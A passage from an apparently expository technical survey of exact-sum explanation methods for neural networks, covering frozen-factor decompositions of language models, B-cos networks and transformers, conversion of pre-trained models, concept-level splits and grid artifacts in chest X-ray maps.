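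Golden's method relies on writing each operation in these models as A(x) · x, where the factor A(x) depends on the input x. The method runs the model once, records every factor, and treats the factors as constants when it computes the gradient. With the factors fixed, each operation is linear, so the whole chain is linear too.

One of the smooth functions is Swish, which computes z · sigmoid(z). At z = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid gives a weight of 0.88, and 0.88 × 2 recovers the output. The ordinary derivative is 1.09 because it includes how the sigmoid changes with z, and 1.09 × 2 gives 2.18, which is more than the output.

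For normalisation, which divides a list of values by a measure of their overall size, the method treats that size as a constant. The ordinary gradient doesn't work here because doubling all the values leaves the output unchanged, so the values times their gradients add up to zero, whatever the output is.

In attention, each token (a word or part of a word) receives a weighted average of information from itself and other tokens. The model computes the weights by comparing the tokens with each other. The method freezes these weights, which leaves an ordinary weighted average.

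The result is one matrix for each token of the prompt. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) and adding the products gives the output embedding, from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token. The sum has no constant term left over because the linear layers of these models have no biases. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³ in double-precision arithmetic, which is close to rounding error. The reconstruction from ordinary gradients was far from the true output. For a prompt of eight tokens, the computation took about 10 seconds on a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

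The matrices are valid for one prompt only. In a bias-free ReLU network, the W(x) that gives the exact sum also predicts how the score responds to small changes, because the network is linear throughout a small region around each image. With smooth functions such as Swish, the frozen weights still give the exact sum but don't correctly predict small changes. If z rises from 2 to 2.1 in the Swish example, the output rises by 0.109. The ordinary derivative predicts this correctly, but the frozen weight predicts 0.088. Golden acknowledges that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away, but considers this less important for language models, since their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and never the points in between.

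Golden also offers some evidence that the matrices carry meaning. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' dominant directions in the later layers of a Qwen model corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". In a pilot experiment, he computed the matrices at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed their output into the processing of other prompts. Another Qwen model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". This suggests that the matrices contain information about the concept, but it does not test whether each token's contribution matches its effect on the output.

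Frozen factors can also give an exact sum that is useless as an explanation. Ancona and colleagues showed that basic layer-wise relevance propagation replaces the derivative of each nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input, which for Swish is exactly the frozen sigmoid. Softplus outputs about 0.7 when its input is near zero, so this ratio can become very large. At an input of 0.01, it is about 70. The products still add up to the unit's output, but the unit's inputs get contributions 70 times their weighted values, most of which then cancel. The method failed to produce meaningful maps in the paper's experiments with softplus and sigmoid networks, and Ancona and colleagues suspect these extreme ratios are the cause.

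### What remains for a special architecture to offer

The freezing step is not specific to language and also applies to vision transformers, which consist of the same kinds of operation. Their layers usually have biases, though, which would leave a b(x) to report separately. Ordinary ReLU networks and transformers can therefore both be written as exact sums, as long as the biases are either counted or left out of the network. A network designed to be interpretable must offer something more. BagNets offer separate contributions, which neither W(x) nor frozen factors provide, because the weight on one pixel can depend on all the others.

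Another reason to design a special network would be to get maps that people can read. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, accept that a linear map accurately summarises a ReLU network for each input, but object that these maps are hard for people to interpret and tend to score poorly in quantitative tests. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based maps of an image network varied much more from pixel to pixel than maps made by covering parts of the image. Srinivas and Fleuret noticed that gradient-based maps pick out the edges of objects more than their interiors.

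Part of the difficulty exists even in linear classifiers. Suppose an object adds 1 to the brightness of the first of two pixels, while the lighting adds 3 to both, so that their values are 4 and 3. A classifier that subtracts the second pixel from the first gets a score of 1, which is the object's share, under any lighting. The contributions, 4 and −3, add up to the score and describe the calculation correctly. The −3 looks like strong evidence against the object, but there is no such evidence at the second pixel, which the classifier uses only to cancel the lighting. Böhle and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that weights must similarly cancel distractors, such as the background of a photograph, so we cannot expect the weights to look like the object.

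The output of a B-cos network is still an exact sum of pixel contributions. B-cos networks have no biases, because Böhle and colleagues found that biases improved accuracy only slightly. They differ from X-DNNs in alignment, meaning that training pushes their weights to resemble the patterns they respond to.

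## How B-cos networks train their weights to resemble the input

The alignment between a weight vector and an input is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) built networks in which a unit can produce a large output only if its weights align with its input. Each unit of these CoDA networks computes a weight vector w(x) of length at most 1 for each input and outputs w(x)ᵀx. This makes the whole network a linear map that depends on the input, so the pixel contributions add up exactly to the class score. CoDA networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, but they took much longer to train, and the researchers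 had no result for the full ImageNet.

*Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) then applied CoDA layers to ImageNet in hybrid networks, where they replace the last blocks of a trained network. According to Böhle's thesis, accuracy fell from 76.1% for the original ResNet-50 to 71.4% for the hybrid with the most CoDA layers. The hybrids also gave evidence that alignment matters. Contributions traced back through the CoDA layers alone located objects well, but localisation became worse as soon as the calculation included ResNet blocks, although those blocks are also linear for any given image.

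### The B-cos unit

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, obtained alignment from a simpler unit, whose weights stay fixed after training as in an ordinary network. An ordinary unit without a bias computes

wᵀx = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

Here ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. Such a unit can produce a large output with badly aligned weights, as long as the weights are large enough. The B-cos unit prevents this by scaling the weight vector to length 1, written ŵ. It also multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

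B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The researchers choose the number B before training, often 2. At B = 1 the extra factor disappears and the unit is linear. Since ŵᵀx equals ‖x‖ cos(x, ŵ), the size of the output is

|B-cos(x; w)| = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, ŵ)|^B ≤ ‖x‖

The output never exceeds the length of the input x, and reaches it only if the weight vector ŵ points exactly along x. Raising a cosine below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so a larger B penalises poor alignment more heavily.

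The two-pixel lighting example above shows the effect. Its input, (4, 3), has length 5. The table compares the weight vector that cancels the lighting, scaled to length 1, with two other weight vectors.

| Weight vector ŵ | Cosine | Output at B = 1 | Output at B = 2 | Output at B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), same direction as the input | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0), first pixel only | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
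| (0.71, −0.71), cancels the lighting | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

At B = 2, the unit that cancels the lighting produces only 2% of the aligned unit's output, and larger weights cannot make up the difference. The B-cos unit therefore discourages weights that cancel a distractor, which are the same weights that gave the puzzling negative contribution in the linear classifier. Cancelling the distractor was useful, though, so a network discouraged from doing it has to separate the classes in some other way.

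Böhle and his co-authors illustrate the effect of B with two small classification problems. Both contain the same cluster of points to recognise, but the points of the other class lie in different places. With B = 1, the best weight vector differs between the two problems because it has to separate the cluster from the other class. As B grows, the best vectors for both problems turn towards the cluster. The unit then responds to inputs that resemble its weights, which makes the weights easier to interpret.

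According to the 2022 paper, earlier researchers had tried an equivalent of the B = 2 unit to improve accuracy. The new idea was to use it for explanation. When B is above 1, the unit is nonlinear, so a stack of B-cos layers can learn complicated functions without a ReLU between them.

### From a stack of layers to one weight per pixel

All units in a fully connected layer receive the same input vector a, so we can write the layer as

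layer(a) = D(a) Ŵ a

The rows of Ŵ are the units' weight vectors, each of length 1. D(a) is a diagonal matrix with each unit's factor |cos|^(B−1) on its diagonal. A ReLU layer has the same form, but its diagonal entries are all 0 or 1, while those of D(a) can take any value from 0 to 1.

With L layers, the scores are

D_L Ŵ_L · … · D₂ Ŵ₂ · D₁ Ŵ₁ · x = W(x) x

Each D depends on the input of its own layer, and so on the image. Once the network has processed the image, every factor is a known matrix, and their product is the single matrix W(x). It has one row per class and one column per input value. A pixel has several input values, one per colour channel, so its contribution to class c is the sum over those channels:

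contribution of pixel p to class c = Σ_k W_c,p,k(x) · x_p,k

where k runs over the channels.

In an example with B = 2, the input is again (4, 3), and the first layer has the weight vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). Their outputs are 5 and 3.2, as in the table, and their cosines are 1 and 0.8. The output unit has the weight vector (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with (5, 3.2) is 5.56 and its cosine is 0.94, so the score is 5.21. The weight on the first pixel is 0.94 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 1.05, and the weight on the second is 0.94 × (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.34. The pixels contribute 4.20 and 1.01, which add up to the score of 5.21.

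Software can compute the row of W(x) for a class in one backward pass by holding the cosine factors constant. Golden later applied the same step to language models.

The same calculation works for any unit inside the network, because the layers below it also collapse into one matrix. In one layer of a DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found units that responded to wheels, faces or eyes of various colours, sizes and poses. Several units responded mainly to watermarks. The 500 images that most activated one of these units came from only a fraction of the classes. A watermark is therefore useful evidence for this classifier, though it has nothing to do with the object in the photograph.

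### Why training should align the weights

The B-cos formula only makes alignment worthwhile. Whether the weights end up aligned depends on training. B-cos networks use the binary cross-entropy loss, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. For an image of class c, the loss is

−log σ(s_c + β) − Σ_{k≠c} log(1 − σ(s_k + β))

Here s_k is the score of class k divided by a fixed constant, σ is the sigmoid and β is a constant shared by all classes. The first term falls as the score of the correct class rises. The argument for alignment is that each unit's output has a limit that larger weights cannot raise, so the network's output has one too. The score reaches this limit only if every unit along the way aligns with its input. Training that raises the correct class's score should therefore turn the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

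The more common softmax loss would give a weaker reason to expect the weights to resemble the input, because a network can reduce it without making the correct class's score large. When the loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, the size of each score matters, and the probabilities need not add up to 1. In an example by Böhle and colleagues, the same bird photograph gets 97.6% for "goldfinch" and 94.08% for "bunting". Böhle mentions preliminary experiments in which the choice between the two losses affected how easy the explanations were to understand.

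Training pushes the weights to align with the input, but this argument doesn't establish how closely they end up aligned. If every unit in a layer aligned perfectly with the same input, all of them would have the same weights and the layer would be useless for telling images apart. A trained network must also compromise between many images. A high score doesn't prove that W(x) is well aligned with the image either, because longer effective weights can also raise the score. In a single unit, the effective weight vector has a length of at most 1, but in a stack, several units can add to the same score and the length can exceed 1. The effective weights in the two-layer example, (1.05, 0.34), have a length of 1.10, which accounts for part of the score.

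The pressure on the weights to align with the input fades during training. Once the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%, the loss pushes that class's score up with less than 1% of its full strength. In the CoDA networks, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele countered this by dividing the scores by a larger constant, so that the network needed better alignment to reach the same probability. The contribution maps then located objects better, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 93.2% when the constant rose from 10 to 1,000.

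The 2022 paper's evidence that B-cos weights align with the input is mostly indirect. The researchers trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with values of B from 1 to 2.5. As B increased, pictures of the effective weights looked more like the horse or car in the photograph. When images of several classes were arranged in a grid, a larger share of a class's positive contribution also fell on the right image. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of B, because the researchers also changed two scaling constants with it. High powers of the cosine shrink the signal from layer to layer, so they multiplied each layer's output by one constant and divided the final scores by another, setting both separately for each B.

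In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) directly measured the cosine between inputs and effective weights in language models. A larger B generally gave stronger alignment, but the results at B = 2.5 were mixed.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the alignment between weights and input is due to the B-cos unit. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the unit to networks that process graphs, states that the effective weights of a ReLU network do not in general have a comparable interpretation. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) reports results suggesting that ordinary trained networks already contain meaningful alignment, which a modified backward pass can bring out. If that is right, B-cos training strengthens alignment that already exists. But the modified backward pass aims at an average of the weights for similar inputs, which need not reproduce the score of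 the actual image. A B-cos network avoids this problem because the weights in the picture are the same ones that give the exact sum.

### Keeping constants out of the sum

B-cos layers have no biases, so the sum of pixel contributions leaves out no bias term b(x). In their 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues trained small B-cos networks with biases on CIFAR-10 and compared the two highest-scoring classes for each image. With batch normalisation, the bias term accounted for most of the gap between the two scores, so a map of the pixel contributions would have left out most of the reason for the prediction. With another kind of normalisation, the bias term tended to favour the runner-up.

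The β in the loss is the same for every class and is added after the scores are computed, so it cannot change which class scores highest, and the contributions still add up to the score. The 2023 paper sets β to log(1/(C − 1)) for C classes, so that a score of zero corresponds to a probability of 1/C. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, β is −6.9. The correct class then needs a score of 6.9 to reach a probability of 50%, while the other classes add hardly any loss at a score of zero. Training therefore favors positive evidence for the correct class over negative evidence against the other 999.

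Normalisation layers usually add constants too, because they subtract an average from their values and add a learned shift after rescaling them. The 2022 networks did without normalisation. For the 2023 networks, the researchers adapted it in three ways:

- They dropped the learned shift, which is a bias.
- They treated the rescaling as one more input-dependent factor in W(x).
- They kept the subtraction of the average only where the layer calculates that average from the current image, because the subtraction is then a linear operation on the image. They removed the stored average of batch normalisation, which acts as a bias.

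Many of the networks also use MaxOut, which replaces each unit with two B-cos units and passes on the larger output. This is a switch like max-pooling, so the network remains an exact weighted sum for each image. At least one of the two units must still align well to produce a large output. Böhle and colleagues preferred MaxOut to ReLU because it made their networks without normalisation much easier to train. It also let them include B = 1 in the CIFAR-10 comparison, since a stack of B = 1 units without a switch would be linear. MaxOut roughly doubles the number of weights, and most of the 2023 networks do not use it.

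### Six channels per pixel

Images normally have three channels, for red, green and blue, with values between 0 and 1. A black pixel is then (0, 0, 0), so its contribution is zero whatever its weights are. Since training rewards large scores, such a network would favour bright regions. Böhle and colleagues adopted a remedy from the CoDA networks, which is to encode each pixel with six values:

(r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b)

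If the effective weights on these values are w₁ to w₆, the pixel contributes

w₁r + w₂g + w₃b + w₄(1 − r) + w₅(1 − g) + w₆(1 − b)
= (w₁ − w₄)r + (w₂ − w₅)g + (w₃ − w₆)b + (w₄ + w₅ + w₆)

The last bracket does not multiply any colour value, so it works like a bias for this pixel. It varies between images because the weights come from W(x). A black pixel's whole contribution comes from this bracket. For example, with the weights (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.3, 0.3), a black pixel contributes 0.6 and a pure red one contributes 1.2.

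The network has no biases in its layers, but the encoding gives every pixel a constant term. Summed over the image, these terms can have the same effect as b(x) in an ordinary network, except that the map assigns them to places in the image. The contributions measure the score relative to an input of all zeros, which no image can produce because r and 1 − r cannot both be zero. Replacing part of an image with black therefore does not reduce that part's contribution to zero. Shrinking all pixel values by the same factor leaves the predictions of the bias-free X-DNNs unchanged, but it can change those of B-cos networks, because halving r, for example, increases 1 − r.

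The encoding does not entirely remove the preference for certain colours. The six values of a pixel always add up to 3, which is why the 2022 paper says that dark and bright pixels have the same amount of signal. But the limit on a unit's output depends on the length of its input vector, which is 1.73 for a black or white pixel and 1.22 for a medium grey one.

Some networks learned to produce a constant even without biases. Böhle and colleagues noticed that their maps for certain ImageNet models highlighted the edges of every image. These edges made large positive contributions to all classes, while the object's features made negative contributions to the wrong classes. The maps showed this correctly but were hard to understand. Subtracting the average map over all classes removed the common amount and made the object visible again.

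The researchers preferred to change the training, however. Normally the target for each wrong class is a probability of 0, which always rewards pushing its score further down. They raised the target to 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and the network meets this target exactly when the score is zero. Models trained this way produced maps that focused on the object. The pixel contributions added up exactly to the output both before and after the change, but whether people could make sense of the map depended on the loss.

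### How to read the coloured pictures

B-cos papers usually show an explanation as a colour picture in which the object seems to have been cut out of the photograph. The picture does not come from masking the photograph. It shows the row of W(x) for the class, which the researchers turn into colours in three steps:

1. They keep only the pixels whose contribution, summed over the six channels, is positive.
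2. They rescale each pair of weights, such as those on r and 1 − r, to add up to 1, and use the first of the two as the colour value. Weights of 0.6 and 0.2 give a red value of 0.75.
3. They make each pixel more or less opaque according to the length of its weight vector. In the 2022 paper, the 0.5% of pixels with the longest vectors are fully opaque.

The second step depends on the six-channel encoding. Alignment determines the direction of a weight vector but not its length, so the colour has to be recoverable from the direction alone. With three channels this is impossible, because an almost black pixel such as (0.001, 0, 0) has the same direction as pure red, (1, 0, 0). With six channels, every colour has its own direction, so the picture reproduces a pixel's colour if the weights on that pixel align well with its six values.

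The resemblance to the object thus shows that the weights have aligned with the input. Each row of W(x) combines the small filters of the first layer in proportions that the network sets anew for each photograph, so the resemblance does not come from a stored image of the class. Böhle and colleagues point out that for classes such as "gondola" and "golfcart", the weights also reproduce parts of the background, which the network uses as evidence.

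The picture leaves out the negative contributions. If the positive contributions to a class add up to 10 and the negative ones to −8, the score is 2, but the picture shows only the pixels that contribute to the 10. Without the negative contributions the score would be 10, and the picture could look the same. Opacity depends on the weights alone, so a pixel with a long but poorly aligned weight vector can appear fully opaque while contributing almost nothing. Checking the sum requires the contribution map, with its positive and negative values, which the researchers also use in their quantitative tests.

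Böhle argues that the effective weights suit human users because they resemble the relevant parts of the image and locate them well. He adds that he did not test their usefulness in studies with participants.

### Accuracy and computing time

The CIFAR-10 experiment showed a small cost for stronger alignment. These are the accuracies of the network with MaxOut:

| B | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
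|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 92.4% |

From B = 1.25 onwards, accuracy tended to fall while scores on the grid test improved. Without MaxOut, the B = 2 network reached 91.5% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for a ResNet-56.

For ImageNet, Böhle and colleagues converted the designs of four standard networks and trained the B-cos versions from scratch:

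| Network | Conventional, top-1 accuracy | B-cos, top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

With longer training, the B-cos DenseNet-121 also reached 74.4% accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the B-cos networks, because MaxOut gives them more weights. A B-cos DenseNet-121 with two units per neuron has 15.8 million weights, compared with 7.9 million for the conventional network. When the researchers reduced it to 8.0 million, its accuracy was 73.2%, and a version of the original size without MaxOut reached 72.6%. Scaling the weights and calculating the cosines increased computing time by up to 60% over ordinary networks of the same size, in both training and use, though the researchers expected a better implementation to reduce this.

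The 2023 networks, with adapted normalisation, came closer to the accuracy of their conventional counterparts. Under standard training, the B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9%, only 0.2 points below the conventional one. When Böhle and colleagues removed the biases from the conventional ResNet-50, the B-cos version was 2.4 points better. This suggests that much of the remaining loss of accuracy comes from giving up biases rather than from the B-cos unit. With 600 passes through the training data instead of 90, and more varied distortions of the images, a B-cos ResNet-152 reached 80.2%, 2.1 points below the conventional network. For the more recent ConvNeXt design, the gap was up to 5 points. The researchers attribute this larger gap to a training procedure that others had tuned for the conventional version.

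The longer training improved the accuracy but not the maps. For ResNet-152, the average score in the grid test fell from 91.3% to 85.3%.

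## Extending B-cos sums to transformers, pre-trained models and concepts

The B-cos image classifiers described so far are convolutional networks trained from scratch. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, and training a large one from scratch takes a lot of compute. Pixel contributions also show where the evidence is but not what kind of evidence it is. Researchers have since built B-cos transformers, found a way to convert pre-trained networks into B-cos networks, and split class scores among concepts as well as pixels.

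### Attention as a weighted sum

A vision transformer represents an image as a list of tokens, each a vector of numbers that describes one region. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token. It compares the query of token i with the key of token j to get an attention weight A_ij, and a softmax makes the weights for each i positive and equal to 1 in total. The output for token i is the weighted average of the values:

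output_i = Σ_j A_ij(P) · V p_j

Here p_j is token j, V is the matrix that computes the values, and P is all the tokens together. If we freeze the attention weights, as in Golden's method for language models, the output is linear in the values, and so in the tokens. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) point out in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* that the layer then becomes one more matrix in the product W(x).

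Suppose three tokens have scalar values 5, 1 and 0, and the attention weights for the third token are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The third token's output is 4.1, to which the three tokens contribute 4, 0.1 and 0. If the third token then changes so that its query matches the second token instead of the first, while its value stays at 0, the weights become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and the output falls to 1.3. The third token's contribution is 0 in both cases, even though changing that token alone lowered the output by 2.8.

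The sum therefore shows which values the layer combined and in what proportions, but not why it gave them those weights. The weights come from comparing queries and keys inside A(P), which the calculation treats as given. B-cos layers have a similar limitation, because their cosine factors also depend on the image. But a cosine factor only scales down the output of one unit, while attention weights determine which parts of the image the output comes from.

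Ordinary attention does not push the weights to resemble the image, since a network can enlarge its output by enlarging V. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele therefore used B-cos layers in place of V and the matrix that combines the outputs. They also applied layer normalisation, which rescales each token, only when calculating the attention weights, because elsewhere it would cancel the larger output that good alignment produces.

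A transformer has no built-in information about token position, so designers usually add a learned position vector to each token. In a B-cos network, the weights would then have to align with particular content at particular positions. B-cos transformers instead multiply the attention weights by a learned weight for each pair of positions, a change that made the networks clearly more accurate. Position therefore affects the score only through the attention weights, and the contribution map assigns none of the score to position.

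The researchers trained transformers of three sizes on the features of a B-cos DenseNet-121. In nearly all combinations, these were at least as accurate as conventional transformers on conventional features, although the researchers warn that such comparisons depend heavily on training settings. In the grid test, the built-in maps scored on average 2.47 times as high as the best post-hoc method applied to the same networks. That method, attention rollout, combines the attention weights of all layers and ignores the rest of the network. It gives the same map for every class, so it could hardly do well in the grid test, which measures whether maps distinguish between classes. The built-in maps also did better in a test that deletes pixels, by a factor of 1.99.

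### Converting a trained network

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, start from a network that someone else has already trained. They observe that a conventional network is equivalent to a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, apart from details that one can rewrite. The conversion has four steps:

1. Adapt the first layer to six colour channels. Conventional networks subtract the average from each channel and divide by the standard deviation, which turns 1 − r into exactly the negative of the normalised r. Replacing a weight w on red by w/2 on r and −w/2 on 1 − r therefore leaves the output unchanged.
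2. Keep the ReLUs and the lengths of the weight vectors. A ReLU is a MaxOut unit in which one of the two alternatives is always zero.
3. Raise B to 2 and set all biases to zero. This changes the network's outputs.
4. Fine-tune the network on its original task, for up to 90 passes through the training data, to recover its accuracy.

The second step removes the limit on each unit's output that the argument for alignment relied on. Arya and colleagues argue that a normalisation layer after a B-cos layer cancels any change of scale, so larger weights have no advantage there, but not every B-cos layer is followed by one. When they did scale the weights to length 1 in six vision transformers, five became more accurate.

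The first step, normalisation, changes what a contribution means. In the original B-cos encoding, every pixel has at least one non-zero value. After normalisation, a pixel of exactly average colour has only zero values, so it contributes nothing whatever its weights are, as in the bias-free X-DNNs.

In a ResNet-18, each part of the conversion strongly affected the grid score. Fine-tuned without biases, the network scored 33.9% in the grid test at B = 1 and 87.6% at B = 2, while its accuracy was 70.6% and 71.5% respectively. Keeping the biases lowered the grid score at B = 2 to 47.2%, although it made almost no difference in a ResNet-50. Restoring the stored averages of batch normalisation, which act as biases, reduced the ResNet-18's grid score from 86.8% to 28.8% but its accuracy by only half a point. A network can therefore classify almost equally well while its pixel contributions become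 much worse at locating the object.

The table gives top-1 ImageNet accuracy for some of the twelve networks. The last column compares the number of passes through the data needed to train the B-cos network from scratch with the number the converted network needed to match it.

| Network | Conventional | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 3.1× |
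| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 2.0× |
| ResNet-50, improved training | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0× |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0× |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 9.0× |
| ViT-L with convolutional first layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | none |

On average, the converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and they reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster. The speed-up excludes the original training, which is reasonable if the trained network already exists. Much of the accuracy gain over conventional networks comes from the extra training. When Arya and colleagues gave the conventional networks the same 90 additional passes, only two of the twelve converted networks were still more accurate. Converting the strongest ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points.

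The converted networks' maps located objects about as well as those of B-cos networks trained from scratch. For DenseNet-121, the grid score was 91.2% for the converted network, 92.3% for the one trained from scratch, and 20.2% for the same kind of map from the conventional network.

### CLIP, language models and graphs

Arya and colleagues also converted the image half of CLIP, a modified ResNet-50. CLIP gives an image and its caption similar vectors, so it can classify photographs without further training by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a cow". The researchers trained the converted network to reproduce the original's image vectors, using either ImageNet or CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web.

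Across datasets of everyday images, the converted model trained on ImageNet classified 47.2% of images correctly without further training, and the one trained on CC3M classified 44.7%, compared with 51.5% for the original CLIP. On specialised images, such as satellite and medical pictures, the ImageNet model classified 34.3% correctly and the CC3M model 39.0%, compared with 45.2% for CLIP. The ImageNet model was therefore 4.3 percentage points below CLIP on everyday images and 10.9 points below on specialised ones, while the CC3M model was between 6 and 7 points below on both.

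To explain why a photograph matches "cow", the method treats the text vector as fixed weights and traces the similarity back to the pixels. The sum doesn't explain how CLIP's text encoder produced those weights. The maps for the overall similarity were rather diffuse. The researchers obtained sharper ones by averaging the last layer's values with weights that strongly favour positions similar to the text. But these maps add up to the similarity between the text and the new average, not the similarity the model uses to classify the image.

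Wang and colleagues convert a pre-trained language model to B-cos while fine-tuning it for a task. This avoids a separate training stage, so it takes less compute than earlier B-cos methods. Golden's frozen maps give an exact sum without changing the language model, so the reason to convert a model is to align its weights with its input.

*B-cos GNNs* applies B-cos units to graph networks, which process items joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer adds up the vectors of an item's neighbours and applies B-cos units to the total. Addition is linear, so the class score is an exact sum of contributions from the items. The links affect only the weights, much as attention does, and get no contributions themselves. If the links have types, such as single and double bonds, the network also adds numbers for the type to the neighbours' vectors. The map omits these numbers,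 so the items' contributions may not add up to the whole score.

The paper tested the maps on three datasets for which the relevant items are known. It compared these items with the same number of top-ranked items, and the score was the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. The B-cos networks scored 0.84, 0.96 and 0.91, while the best competing method on each dataset scored 0.57, 0.83 and 0.63. Compared with a conventional graph network, they classified images of digits better, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.93 against 0.86, but did worse on compounds screened against lung cancer, with 0.72 against 0.80. According to the paper, agreement with known items measures plausibility, and faithfulness is established by construction. The claim about faithfulness holds in the sense that the contributions add up exactly to the output.

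### Splitting a class score among concepts

If a network mistakes a basketball game for volleyball, the maps for both classes may highlight the players and the ball, so the user learns little about the cause. The model in *FaCT* shows which learned patterns, or concepts, contributed to the score. *FaCT* inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers of a trained B-cos network, whose weights stay fixed.

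An autoencoder is a small network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it. Here the encoder turns the feature vector at each position of the image into activations of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and keeps only the largest, usually 16 or 32. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by its concept's learned vector and sums the results. The later layers receive only this reconstruction, so all the information used to compute the class score passes through the concepts.

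Neither the encoder nor the decoder has biases, and the B-cos layers on both sides are linear maps for a given image. This gives two exact sums:

class score = Σ_k (contribution of concept k)

activation of concept k = Σ_p (contribution of pixel p)

With autoencoders at two depths, one can also split the activation of a late concept into contributions from earlier ones. In an example from the paper, an early concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus", and one for curves contributes 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels. In the basketball photograph, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes, and each class also had one concept that contributed only to it.

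The reconstruction is only approximate, so the sums describe the network with the autoencoder, not the original. Inserting the autoencoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points and added less than 0.2 milliseconds per image. The concepts also depend on how the autoencoder was trained, so the same network can have several exact splits into somewhat different concepts. Autoencoders that kept different numbers of concepts had an average similarity of 0.76 at an early layer and 0.70 at a late one, where 1 would mean identical concepts.

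To check whether a concept highlights the same kind of thing in different images, the researchers compared the highlighted regions using features from DINOv2, a separate vision network. On a scale where a random concept scores 0, the concepts averaged 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of a B-cos network. The 38 volunteers in a user study also found the concepts much easier to interpret than the channels.

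Raters scored early-layer concepts about half a point higher, out of five, when they saw maps of the pixel contributions. However, the paper plots this comparison for concepts that scored at most 2.5 without the maps. Some of these probably scored low by chance, so a new group of raters would likely score them somewhat higher even without the maps.

In the paper's deletion test, the class score and accuracy fell faster when the researchers deleted concepts in order of contribution than in order of gradient or Sobol index, a post-hoc measure based on many random deletions. Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because there were so many concepts that the researchers had to use far fewer random deletions than usual, though these still required more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

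At early layers, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. The cause was a small set of concepts that were active in every image and contributed to every decision. The researchers suspect that these represent the average feature vector, which an autoencoder without biases must build from concepts. If so, these concepts reintroduce the constant that the design removed, and their large contributions carry little information about any particular image. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, but the exact contributions still gave the best deletion order.

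This test supports the ranking of the concepts but not the size of each contribution, because each concept's weight depends on which other concepts are active.

Wolf and colleagues split the class score among training images instead. Their model, SIC, uses a B-cos network to turn an image into a vector, then measures that vector's similarity to the vectors of a few representative training images from each class. The class score is the sum of these similarities, divided by a constant, plus a fixed bias. Each similarity is itself a sum of pixel contributions, so a user can see which training images the new image resembles and which parts of it contribute to the resemblance.

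SIC was 3.7 points less accurate than conventional networks at distinguishing dog breeds, but close to them on two other datasets. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images for testing explanations, it scored higher than an ordinary B-cos network on eight of nine measures. BagNet scored four points higher than SIC on two of the nine.

### Grid patterns in chest X-rays

A doctor may be unable to use a B-cos map even when its contributions add up exactly to the classifier's output. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found that maps for chest X-rays were overlaid with a strong grid pattern unrelated to anatomy.

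The pattern comes from convolutions that shrink the image by computing an output only at every second position. Image detail finer than this spacing shows up in the output as a coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. Aliasing also makes a finely striped shirt show broad bands on television. In a B-cos network, it distorts both the weighted sums and the cosine factors, so the distortion becomes part of W(x).

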